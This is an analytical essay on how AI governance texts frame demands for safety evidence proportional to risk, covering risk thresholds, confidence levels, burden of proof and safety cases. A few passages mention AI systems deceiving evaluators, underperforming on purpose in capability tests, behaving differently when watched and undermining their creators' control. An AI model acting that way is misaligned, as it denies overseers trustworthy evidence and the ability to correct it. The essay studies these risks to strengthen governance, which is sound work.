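# How AI governance proposals word the demand for safety evidence in proportion to risk

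## What a requirement for safety evidence must specify

An evidence requirement for AI is a rule, or a company's public commitment, that a developer must show something about a system's safety before or during a particular step, usually a public release and sometimes the start of a large training run. Since 2023 such requirements have appeared in scientists' open letters, government guidance, companies' safety policies, bills in US states and in Congress, and European law. Most concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because of worries that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure or, more speculatively, could act outside human control. Older industries have worked this way for decades. The operator of a nuclear plant, for example, must persuade a regulator in advance that a serious accident is unlikely enough.

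Many of the AI texts also call for stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater. This is severity-scaled evidence, though drafters tend to write "commensurate" or "proportionate". For example, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training said that confidence should increase with the size of a system's potential effects. Such short phrases leave much of the detail to whoever has to apply them.

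An invented but typical clause is "developers must show with high confidence that the model will not cause mass casualties". An official trying to enforce it would need to know five things.

1. The claim: what exactly must the developer show?
2. The degree of confidence: how sure is "high"?
3. The scaling: does the required confidence rise if the model could kill millions rather than dozens?
4. The judge: who decides whether the developer has shown it?
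5. The consequence: what happens if the evidence falls short?

The clause gives a rough answer to the first two and none to the rest.

### The claim

Read literally, "will not cause mass casualties" demands zero risk, which no developer can show for any product. A workable claim needs a risk limit (also called a risk threshold), the highest probability and severity of harm that the rule accepts. Regulators in other industries set numerical limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing, 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

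For AI, the only figures so far are illustrative. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a deployment period. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills a thousand people or more. These figures are hard to compare because they cover different events and periods, and the table in *Affirmative safety* gives no period.

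Such details can decide the outcome. Koessler and colleagues point out that a twelve-month window would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They also ask what counts as causing harm. If criminals already attack hospitals' computers without the model, the sensible measure is the increase the model causes. Someone must then set the baseline and decide whether it includes models that competitors are about to release. If it does, each company can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

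### How small a risk, and how sure

The repaired clause might require developers to show, with 95% confidence, that the model's yearly probability of causing mass casualties is at most 1 in 10,000. The 1 in 10,000 is the risk limit, and the 95% is the confidence level, or how sure one must be that the limit is met. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow and whose sunny forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20. The forecast is about tomorrow's weather, and the 95% describes the forecaster's record.

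A rule needs a confidence level as well as a risk limit. In a hypothetical case, one developer estimates its model's risk at 1 in 20,000, but from weak evidence, with a 30% chance that the true risk exceeds the limit. Another estimates 1 in 15,000 from much better evidence, with only a 3% chance that the true risk exceeds the limit. If the rule sets only a risk limit, both pass. Under the repaired clause, which adds a confidence level, only the second passes, even though its estimate is higher.

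Suppose that in the remaining 5% of cases, where the evidence is misleading, the true risk is 1 in 100. Those cases alone contribute a probability of 5 in 10,000, which brings the overall chance of disaster to roughly six times the stated limit. For very grave harms, doubt about the evidence can outweigh the risk the evidence describes, so a strict limit with a lax confidence level protects people less than it appears to.

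A developer can also make a stronger safety claim by accepting less confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues contrast a bold claim ("no cyber risk") held with modest confidence and a weaker claim (that harm above a given dollar amount, in the billions, has at most a given probability) held with more confidence. If a requirement sets only the acceptable risk or only the confidence level, the developer can choose the other.

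Some rules use a safety margin instead of a stated confidence level. The margin is a gap between the estimated risk and the limit, which allows for error in the estimate. If estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, a rule with a limit of 1 in 10,000 might require an estimate of 1 in 100,000 or lower. A margin serves much the same purpose as a confidence level without requiring anyone to state a probability about a probability, but its reliability depends on the guess about how wrong the estimates can be.

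### Thresholds and safety cases

Hardly anyone can estimate the risk from a frontier model well, because there are few past incidents to count and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Most AI texts therefore use a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stricter duties, such as being able to give a novice real help with a pathogen. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A compute threshold, based on the amount of calculation used in training, is even cruder. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 operations to pick out models that may pose systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Koessler and colleagues would use compute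 only as a first filter for models that need a closer look.

A developer whose model is below a capability threshold can argue that the model is unable to do the dangerous thing, and can test that fairly directly. Once the model crosses the threshold, the developer needs a different argument. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on control (safeguards would stop the model or its users), then on trustworthiness (the model could do the dangerous thing but reliably will not), and finally on deference (credible AI advisers vouch for other systems). Buhl and colleagues think reasonable inability arguments were already possible in 2024 but found much less science behind the others. The evidence is therefore weakest for models above the threshold, which need the strongest evidence.

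Such arguments usually take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that it must be defensible. Test results alone do not qualify, because the developer has to explain why they imply that the risk is acceptable. A safety case makes doubts easier to see, and small doubts about each component add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a cyber-misuse case with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

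### Who has to prove it, and to whom

Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof from the standard of proof, which AI texts often confuse. The burden of proof determines which party must produce the evidence and loses if it falls short. The standard of proof is how convincing that evidence must be. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The claimant in a civil suit also carries the burden, but usually has to show only that the claim is more likely than not. The confidence level is a standard of proof expressed as a number.

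For frontier AI, who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the standard of proof, because the evidence is often inconclusive and the party with the burden loses when it is. Wasil and colleagues put the burden on developers, who would have to show a regulator that each category of risk stays below a limit the regulator has set. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as starting from the same presumption, that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a change from finding failures afterwards to proving safety.

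*Taking control* (2023) objects to responsible scaling policies, the company policies that tie stricter safeguards to rising capability. It argues that policies built on tests for dangerous capabilities reverse the burden of proof, because they let scaling continue until the danger has already appeared. The objection is fair if, after an ambiguous test, a company can treat the failure to find a dangerous ability as permission to continue. But if the company must also show that its testers tried hard enough to have found the ability, it still carries the burden.

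The draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress in 2026 is an explicit example of the opposite arrangement. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models and publish reports, but only the Department of Commerce could seek to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. So developers would produce much of the evidence, but the government would have to make the case for a halt.

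A requirement for safety evidence must specify who judges it, which could be someone inside or outside the company. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has an internal Safety Advisory Group assess whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Insiders know the system best, but they also have the most to gain from its approval. Koessler and colleagues warn that a firm risk limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. They consider regulators the more legitimate body to set limits, since the harm would fall on the public.

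Proposals also differ in what happens when the evidence falls short. A shortfall can block the release, or require the company to add safeguards and try again, notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. If a requirement sets none of these consequences, the company only has to write a report.

### Why the demand might grow with the harm

Someone who approves models can err by approving a dangerous one or holding back a safe one. If the worst a model might do is give out wrong refunds, the two mistakes do about equal harm, and a fairly good guess is enough. If a model might help kill a hundred thousand people, wrongly approving it does vastly more harm than delaying it needlessly for a few months, and the deaths, unlike the delay, are irreversible. The approver should therefore be much surer that this model is safe before approving it. Decision theory can turn this comparison into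 a formula for the required confidence, but the reasoning holds without the formula.

"Stronger evidence for greater harm" could mean a lower risk limit, or the same limit with a higher confidence level. Clymer and colleagues recommend the first, with smaller acceptable probabilities for more extreme outcomes. The Dutch nuclear industry's rule allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 people, and 1 in a billion for 1,000, so each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold. Barrett and colleagues take the second approach, writing that required confidence must increase with a system's safety criticality. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software already set the rigour of assurance by the level of risk. In early 2025 Barrett and colleagues knew of no equivalent for frontier AI, which left developers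 to work out for themselves how much assurance was enough.

Strict safety standards delay beneficial uses of AI as well as harmful ones. The same abilities that could help a terrorist make a toxin could help a chemist find a drug. Strict standards also block safe systems whose developers cannot prove their safety, and at the frontier that could be most of them. *Taking control*, which favours strict gating, concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. Until they do, a very high standard would in effect ban the most capable systems. Buhl and colleagues accept that result for sufficiently advanced systems, which they say developers should not deploy until they can be reasonably confident that the risk is acceptable.

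More capable models can do more harm, but they also bring larger benefits, so delaying them forgoes more. Requiring more evidence as capability grows is therefore justified only where the possible harm rises faster than the benefits. That seems likely for mass casualties but is much less clear for moderate, reversible harms. A drafter who raises the requirement at the same rate for every kind of harm will probably delay a lot of useful software.

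### What "commensurate" attaches to

A proposal can demand evidence, mitigations (safeguards such as filters, monitoring and restricted access) or scrutiny by regulators and outside testers in proportion to risk. Suppose a developer's new model crosses a biological capability threshold. The developer adds two layers of filtering, notifies the government and lets outside evaluators in, so mitigations and scrutiny both increase. But to show that the filters work, it relies on the same two-week exercise it used for the previous, weaker model, so the standard of evidence has not risen.

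Much of the existing wording does not specify how strong the evidence must be. Article 56(2)(d) of the EU AI Act calls for risk management measures that are "proportionate to the risks", taking severity and probability into account, but does not set how certain it must be that the measures work. Compute thresholds apply more scrutiny to models trained with more compute. The company policies that the testing organisation METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include conditions for halting development or deployment if mitigations are insufficient, so the decision to halt depends on how the company determines whether they are sufficient.

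More scrutiny often produces more evidence, because outside evaluators run tests. But a developer can run twice as many tests and still have no stated standard for passing them. Drafters may prefer to scale safeguards with risk because an inspector can check whether a filter exists far more easily than whether a belief about it is well founded.

A reader who sees "commensurate" in a letter, a company policy or a bill should first find the noun it modifies, then ask how much evidence is enough, who judges it, and how the demand becomes stricter as models become more capable.

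## Scientists' letters and statements: confidence that grows with the stakes

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, which had more than 27,000 signatures by early May, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also made an early demand for stronger safety evidence where the potential effects are greater. It said labs should not develop powerful systems until there is confidence that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that this confidence must be "well justified" and "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential ...".

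The letter's opening paragraph already quotes an older set of principles, which calls for managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". The later sentence is stricter because it concerns what a company knows, and a company can take more care and spend more money without learning whether its system is safe.

### How confident, and in whose opinion

The letter sets two standards of confidence that don't fit together well. In the sentence about magnitude, the required confidence rises with the stakes. Two paragraphs later, the letter calls for labs and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, so that any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a fixed standard, the highest that criminal courts use, and it is the same for theft as for murder. One could treat the protocols as a floor and require something extra from riskier systems, but it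 is hard to see what the extra would be once no reasonable doubt remains.

A footnote cites the OECD's AI Principles as legal precedent for the phrase "reasonable doubt". The principles require that systems do not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That requirement sets a vague limit on risk, whereas "reasonable doubt" is a standard of proof, so the footnote gives no precedent for it.

If labs may develop a system only after they are confident about its effects, they also need the evidence before the system exists. With nothing yet to test, they can only extrapolate from earlier models.

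The letter does not specify who should decide that confidence is high enough, only that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It calls for independent outside experts to audit the protocols and for governments to create new regulatory authorities, but assigns that decision to neither. It also does not tie the end of the pause to the confidence condition, so a lab could resume training after six months without having learned anything and still meet the letter's main request.

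Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute answered some of its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). To the complaint that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means, the institute replied that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Regulators could use this measure to rank systems, but not to determine how much more confidence to require of a system trained with ten times the computation.

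The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, raised a deeper objection on his blog. He asked whether the same rationale would have applied to the printing press, radio or the aeroplane, since nobody could have been confident about their effects in advance either. The sliding scale is probably the best available answer. If the required confidence depends on the stakes, most new technologies need little of it, and only those that could do enormous and irreversible harm need a lot.

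That answer works only if people roughly agree on how high the stakes are, and in 2023 they did not. Someone who expected GPT-4's successors to slip out of human control would ask for far more evidence than someone who expected better autocomplete. The institute says in the FAQ that AI systems keep growing more powerful and that "we don't know their upper bound", which, taken literally, sets no upper limit on the confidence required.

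A signature is weak evidence that the signer supports any particular sentence in the letter. According to the FAQ, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

### Moving the burden to developers

Bengio and Russell were also among the 25 scientists and governance scholars who published a short consensus paper in *Science* in May 2024. They had released a first version the previous October, and the two versions differ a great deal on evidence.

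In October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, called for safety standards "that depend on model capabilities" and governance "matched to the magnitude" of the risks. Regulators would get access to advanced systems before deployment to check for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems. The main text does not ask for safety cases or safety margins, or assign a burden of proof. If a regulator's staff spent two weeks trying and failing to make a model plan a serious cyberattack, nothing in the October text would oblige the developer to show anything more.

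By May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had closed that gap in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They write that nobody can consider the coming frontier systems "safe unless proven unsafe", for two reasons. First, an evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot reliably show that the model lacks one, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training improves the model. Second, governments may not be able to build the necessary expertise quickly. They conclude that developers should carry the burden of proof and demonstrate "that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits". In the cyberattack example, the developer would now have to explain why two weeks of failed attempts show that the model is safe enough.

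The explanation would be a safety case, like those used in aviation, medical devices and defence software. Governments would set the risk thresholds, employ experts and outside auditors to assess the cases, run their own evaluations, and hold developers liable for false safety claims. The paper leaves governments to decide how much risk is acceptable and offers no number, which is defensible in a paper by scientists, since that choice is political.

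Bengio and colleagues also ask for large safety margins wherever a decision depends on a system not crossing a red line. Suppose the red line is the ability to guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. The developer would have to stop or add safeguards when the model could manage perhaps half the steps, because the testers may have missed some of its ability. Bengio and colleagues expect the margins to shrink as evaluation tools improve. The size of a margin therefore depends on the quality of the tests, and in principle a developer with excellent tests could let a model get quite close to a very dangerous line.

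The *Science* paper also uses the word "commensurate", but applies it to mitigations. It says exceptionally capable systems need "commensurate mitigations", which might include licences, limits on autonomy and security against state-level hackers. Under its proposal, strict requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and relax if progress slows. The paper does not ask for a higher confidence level or a lower risk limit as the possible harm grows. It argues instead that a fixed standard will have much of the same effect.

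### How a fixed standard tightens by itself

Bengio and colleagues argue that safety cases are politically viable among people who disagree about how advanced AI will become, because "it is easier to demonstrate a system is safe when its capabilities are limited".

Suppose a regulator sets a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly probability that a model causes a mass-casualty attack. Suppose also that 100 people a year seriously try to use the model for such an attack.

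- Model A cannot get through the early steps of the work. Its developer shows this with tests, and the limit is fairly easy to meet.
- Model B, without safeguards, would bring 1 in 100 of these attempts to success, which means about one attack a year. To meet the limit, its safeguards must fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts.
- Model C would bring 1 in 10 attempts to success. Its safeguards must fail no more than once in 100,000 attempts.

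Under the same rule, model C's developer needs safeguards ten times as reliable as model B's developer does, and evidence good enough to show that reliability. Model A's developer needs almost no safeguards. Heavier use also makes the requirement stricter, because doubling the number of attempts halves the failure rate that the limit allows.

This gives the rule some appeal to people with opposite forecasts. Those who think progress is about to stall can accept it because weak models will pass with little effort, and those who expect rapid progress can accept it because strong models will face a hard test. They don't have to settle their disagreement first. Under the pause letter's wording, however, somebody must estimate the magnitude of the effects before anyone knows how much confidence to require.

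The demand for safety evidence rises as the model makes an attack more likely, but it does not depend on how many people the attack would kill. If the rule refers only to "mass casualties", the same limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to a model that might help kill a thousand people and one that might help kill ten million. A regulator could fix this with a schedule of limits like the Dutch nuclear rule, which permits a smaller probability for each larger death toll. The schedule would also be fixed, but the evidence required would depend on both the likelihood of an attack and its death toll.

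A more serious problem is that a model's capability also affects the evidence about it. In their list of open research problems, Bengio and colleagues note that more capable systems can better exploit weaknesses in oversight and testing, for example by producing false but compelling output, and that advanced systems might behave differently when they are being evaluated. A model that deliberately performed badly in a dangerous-capability test would look like model A but be model C, and its developer could then meet the standard with an honest but mistaken argument. The standard therefore tightens by itself only as long as the tests keep up with the models, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that they will.

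Even if models are honest, testing can provide only limited confidence. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers assure computer systems that pose significant risks. It holds that when very high confidence is required, testing alone is insufficient and engineers also need a thorough understanding of the system's internal design and operation. Nobody has this understanding of large AI models, which, according to Bengio and colleagues, developers can so far only test by trial and error. Somewhere between model A and model C, then, a fixed standard becomes impossible to meet with current methods. People who want the standard to slow AI development will welcome that, but it weakens the claim that everyone can agree to the standard, because a sceptic who accepted it when models were weak may later find that he has agreed to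 a halt.

### Red lines and high-confidence safety cases

Four of the *Science* authors (Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) also convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists agreed that advanced systems "must be demonstrably aligned with their designer's intent". That sentence does not specify to whom the alignment must be demonstrated. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the text as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

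The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, and deceive its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to do any of the other four. The statement, which came two months before the *Science* paper, puts the onus on developers "to convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed".

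They suggest three ways to do so: rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These differ enormously in strength. A proof, if anyone could produce one for a large model, would settle the matter as long as its assumptions held. Evaluations, as Bengio and colleagues would soon write, cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Since any one of the three would do, a developer will naturally choose evaluation. The claim that the lines "will not be crossed" is also absolute, although Barrett and colleagues point out that developers often cannot support an unqualified yes-or-no claim of safety in practice.

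The fifth red line is the most relevant to safety evidence, because the other four depend on it. If a system can consistently mislead its testers about what it can do, no evaluation of its other abilities is worth much.

At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists tied the demand for safety evidence to capability. They proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability which indicate that a model may be close to a red line. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing. Above them, the developer should submit a "high-confidence safety case", because testing gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model" and is no longer enough. Developers would have to keep monitoring the model after release, and automated checks could shut it down if the safety case's assumptions stopped holding. The demand rises further only for "sufficiently advanced" systems,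 whose safety cases should also cover the company's incentives and lines of accountability.

The Venice text has been published in two versions that define the safety case differently. The version of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) archived in the policy database AGORA defines it as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. In the version reproduced in Gardels's article for the magazine *Noema*, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the developer shows that its design "achieves a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". The two are probably different drafts, since they also differ elsewhere. For example, one calls for research funds to reach a third of AI research and development, and the other "a significant fraction".

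Under the first wording, the standard is the opinion of a group that has no membership list and never votes. The wording makes more sense as a hypothetical test than as a requirement that scientists at large actually be convinced. To be convinced, they would have to see the safety case, and a good safety case for a biologically capable model would contain details of the model's weaknesses that nobody should publish. Under a hypothetical test, an official with access to the confidential file would ask whether competent scientists would find it convincing, much as a court asks what a reasonable person would have done. American judges long decided whether to admit scientific evidence in a similar way, by asking whether specialists generally accepted the method behind it.

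The second wording replaces the scientists' opinion with a property of the system, a low probability of harm. Somebody must then decide how low is low enough, and scientists have no special authority to do so. This fits the *Science* paper's plan, in which governments set the threshold. "Transparent" and "explainable" also suggest a non-specialist reader, such as a civil servant who has to follow the argument and sign the decision.

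The two wordings could give different results. A developer might multiply the small failure probabilities of four safeguards, explain each one clearly, and get a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. A civil servant could follow every step, but if most specialists think two of the safeguards would tend to fail together, the multiplication is invalid. The case would look good under the second wording and fail under the first. A drafter would do well to combine them, with a numerical limit from the government and expert review of the reasoning.

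In both versions, developers must demonstrate safety "to domestic authorities", and states "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. The word "could" makes the most important power in the scheme optional. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, is firmer in one respect, stating that authorities "should require" safety cases and that independent auditors should check them.

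The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 concentrated on deception. According to the organisers' summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists asked governments to require safety assurance from developers through "rigorous safety evaluations, red-teaming, and both pre- and post-deployment monitoring". (Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.) A developer can do all of these without anyone having defined what result would count as safe. The signatories also called for global red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards.

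The signatories warned that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, notes in its *Special Edition* newsletter that earlier IDAIS texts had placed such risks largely in the future. If the signatories are right, the weakness in the self-tightening argument is no longer hypothetical.

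A fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, turned to misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that people with minimal technical skill will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It lists priorities that include hardening the safeguards on frontier models and developing robust ways to evaluate them. Tsinghua's account does not mention how strong the proof must be that the safeguards work.

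### Vague words and no arbiter

The terms "well justified", "convincingly" and "high-confidence" do not specify how much evidence is enough. Two companies with identical evidence could reach opposite conclusions, and the one more willing to take risks would release its model first, which is a flaw in a rule meant to restrain a race.

Defenders can reply that the law also relies on vague standards. Criminal trials go on even though courts have never agreed on a percentage for reasonable doubt. But courts have judges, juries, appeals and many decided cases from which lawyers learn what the words mean in practice, and frontier AI has no comparable body of decisions. A number for "high confidence" would help, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular developer had reached it. The complaint about vagueness is therefore largely about the lack of an arbiter.

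Bengio and colleagues would have the government judge the safety evidence, with help from hired experts and auditors. They put the burden on developers partly because governments may lack the expertise for reliable technical evaluations, but a regulator who cannot test a model well may also struggle to find the flaw in a 200-page argument about it. The best reply is that criticising an argument usually takes less knowledge than building one, and that a reviewer who remains unsure rules against the developer. Liability is a further check, since a company that must pay for false safety claims has a reason to be careful. This works for moderate harms, but for a disaster that kills hundreds of thousands of people it comes too late, and no company could pay the damages.

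Scientists could also be given a more formal role. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, as the place where researchers form a consensus and communicate it to the outside world. The paper sets aside the UN's new scientific panel on AI because the panel's function was still unclear and President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might have jeopardized its role.

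Scientists at an annual conference could settle general questions, such as whether failed attempts to elicit an ability are good evidence that the ability is absent, and how long testers should keep trying. A regulator could then apply the answers to particular models. This seems more workable than asking "the scientific community" to judge each system, because scientists who meet once a year cannot review a confidential safety case in the weeks before a release. It would also give "the scientific community" a definite meaning in the Venice statement.

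### Scientific consensus as the condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a much shorter appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, with Hinton and Bengio among the first to sign. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

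This is a kind of evidence standard. Development is prohibited by default, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to build the system, and they must persuade most of the relevant scientists. The statement specifies no type of evidence, no risk limit and no procedure for establishing that a consensus exists. Its demand also does not scale with risk, since it applies in full to superintelligence and not at all to weaker systems. Developers would also have to meet the second condition, public support, which concerns legitimacy more than evidence because the public could refuse a safe system or welcome a dangerous one.

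The obvious objection is that scientists will never agree. The *Science* paper begins by noting a lack of consensus about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them, even though its writers share many views on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute itself wrote in its 2023 FAQ, "We don't think full consensus on all the difficult issues is possible." A determined minority could also withhold agreement indefinitely. Whether scientists were judged to agree would depend heavily on who counted as a relevant scientist, since many leading researchers work for the companies concerned.

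"Broad" agreement is a weaker requirement than "full" agreement, and other fields have reached it on contested questions. The FAQ's own example is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists, after a voluntary halt to some experiments, drew up rules that prohibited certain work and let the rest continue. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because the Asilomar researchers were a small community and could agree on physical containment, which has no clear equivalent for loss-of-control risk.

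The other reply accepts that the test may be unreachable for now. On the signatories' view, nobody should build a technology with a real chance of killing everyone until most experts agree it is safe. Stuart Russell defended the statement along these lines, as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. That distinction holds if better interpretability or formal guarantees could change experts' minds, because the condition is then a demanding requirement for evidence. If no conceivable evidence would produce a consensus, the condition is a permanent ban, and its supporters ought to defend it as one. The statement would be easier to assess if its drafters had said what sort of result would count.

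"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 29, 2026, came largely from the people who would have to produce safety evidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders signed it. They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond their ability to understand or control them. The passages the association quotes state no evidence standard, but they point to a problem for every standard discussed here. A safety case takes people weeks or months to write and review, and if automated research produces a stronger model in that time, the developer will have evidence about a system it has already replaced.

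## Safety cases and guidance from government safety institutes

The *Science* paper and the Venice statement both call for safety cases but don't specify what one would contain for an AI model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 to assess advanced models, took up that question in 2024. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

In August 2024 AISI announced a research programme on safety cases, borrowing its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. Under that definition, a safety case has to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given use in a given environment. In defence, the ministry has to be convinced, and Buhl and colleagues note that it requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires. AISI had no comparable power over AI developers, because they don't sell to it and don't need its permission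 to release a model.

The programme links evidence to capability. AISI wrote that as models improve, developers have to change both their safeguards and "the evidence required to trust those mitigations". It thought that no model in 2024 was capable enough to escape human control irreversibly, so capability tests were enough to rule that risk out. Much more capable models may need other types of argument and evidence. Unlike the pause letter with its sliding scale, AISI expected the kind of evidence to change with capability, and did not say whether a reviewer should also be surer when the possible harm is greater.

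AISI also warned readers not to expect its 2024 sketches of safety cases to be "high-confidence". It said that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the day. All the known methods for managing very capable models depend on unsolved scientific problems, so anyone writing a case would have to assume the results of experiments that nobody had run. A month later, the Venice scientists asked for a high-confidence safety case for any model that might be close to a red line.

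### An inability case, step by step

In AISI's first detailed template, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) laid out how a developer could argue that its model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks, even with no safeguards. They chose this kind of argument, called an inability argument, because it is the simplest and best understood. Developers already relied on it, usually without spelling it out, when they treated poor scores on dangerous-capability tests as a reason to release a model.

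The developer starts with one broad claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it into narrower claims until test results can support them. Goemans and colleagues deliberately put no number on "unacceptable", because they think nobody could reliably check a frontier model against a numerical limit and that tying test scores to one would suggest a rigour that did not exist. The most important judgement is how much risk is acceptable, given the benefits. They assume that someone outside the process has made it before the safety case begins, but do not say who.

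In the risk model, the developer describes who might attack, how, and what their target would be. In the template's main example, a person with no technical training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer has to examine at least the easiest such scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but AI models have uneven abilities, and one that is useless to a beginner might still save an expert weeks. The developer also has to judge whether its list of scenarios is complete, although governments keep some attack methods secret.

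The list covers only attacks that resemble known ones. For new kinds of attack, the developer promises to monitor the model after release, revise the safety case if it finds any, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm might occur before monitoring detects it, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot withdraw them.

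Nobody can test the model on a real power station, so the developer uses a proxy task, capture-the-flag puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. To set a pass mark, the developer would ideally ask untrained people and apprentices to try the same puzzles using only internet search. If the untrained people solved 10% of them and the apprentices 40%, a model that solved fewer than 40% would count as below apprentice level, and a cautious developer might set the mark at 30%. Goemans and colleagues recommend such conservative thresholds but do not say how conservative they should be. The experiment is an imperfect guide because volunteers lack a real attacker's motivation, and testers under commercial pressure may pick puzzles that the model does badly on.

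The model can attempt the puzzles on its own, with hints from a tester, or as an assistant to a human participant. The last option is closest to the scenario but is expensive and hard to do well. Tests of the model alone cover a different danger, which is that a skilled attacker might build an automated agent that outperforms the attacker working with a chatbot. The developer should justify its choice of settings with expert advice. Goemans and colleagues leave open how many evaluation setups are enough.

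A score of 12% on the puzzles means little unless the testers got the best out of the model by refining their prompts, giving it tools such as a web browser, and training it further on worked examples. Limited effort may be enough when the concern is unsophisticated attackers, but for sophisticated ones testers should keep going until extra effort brings little improvement. The demand for evidence therefore rises with the attacker's skill, but not with the number of people who might be hurt. "Little improvement" is also a matter of judgement, and a tester with a small budget will reach that point sooner. In 2026 AISI found that allowing AI agents more computing power during a test changed their measured capability.

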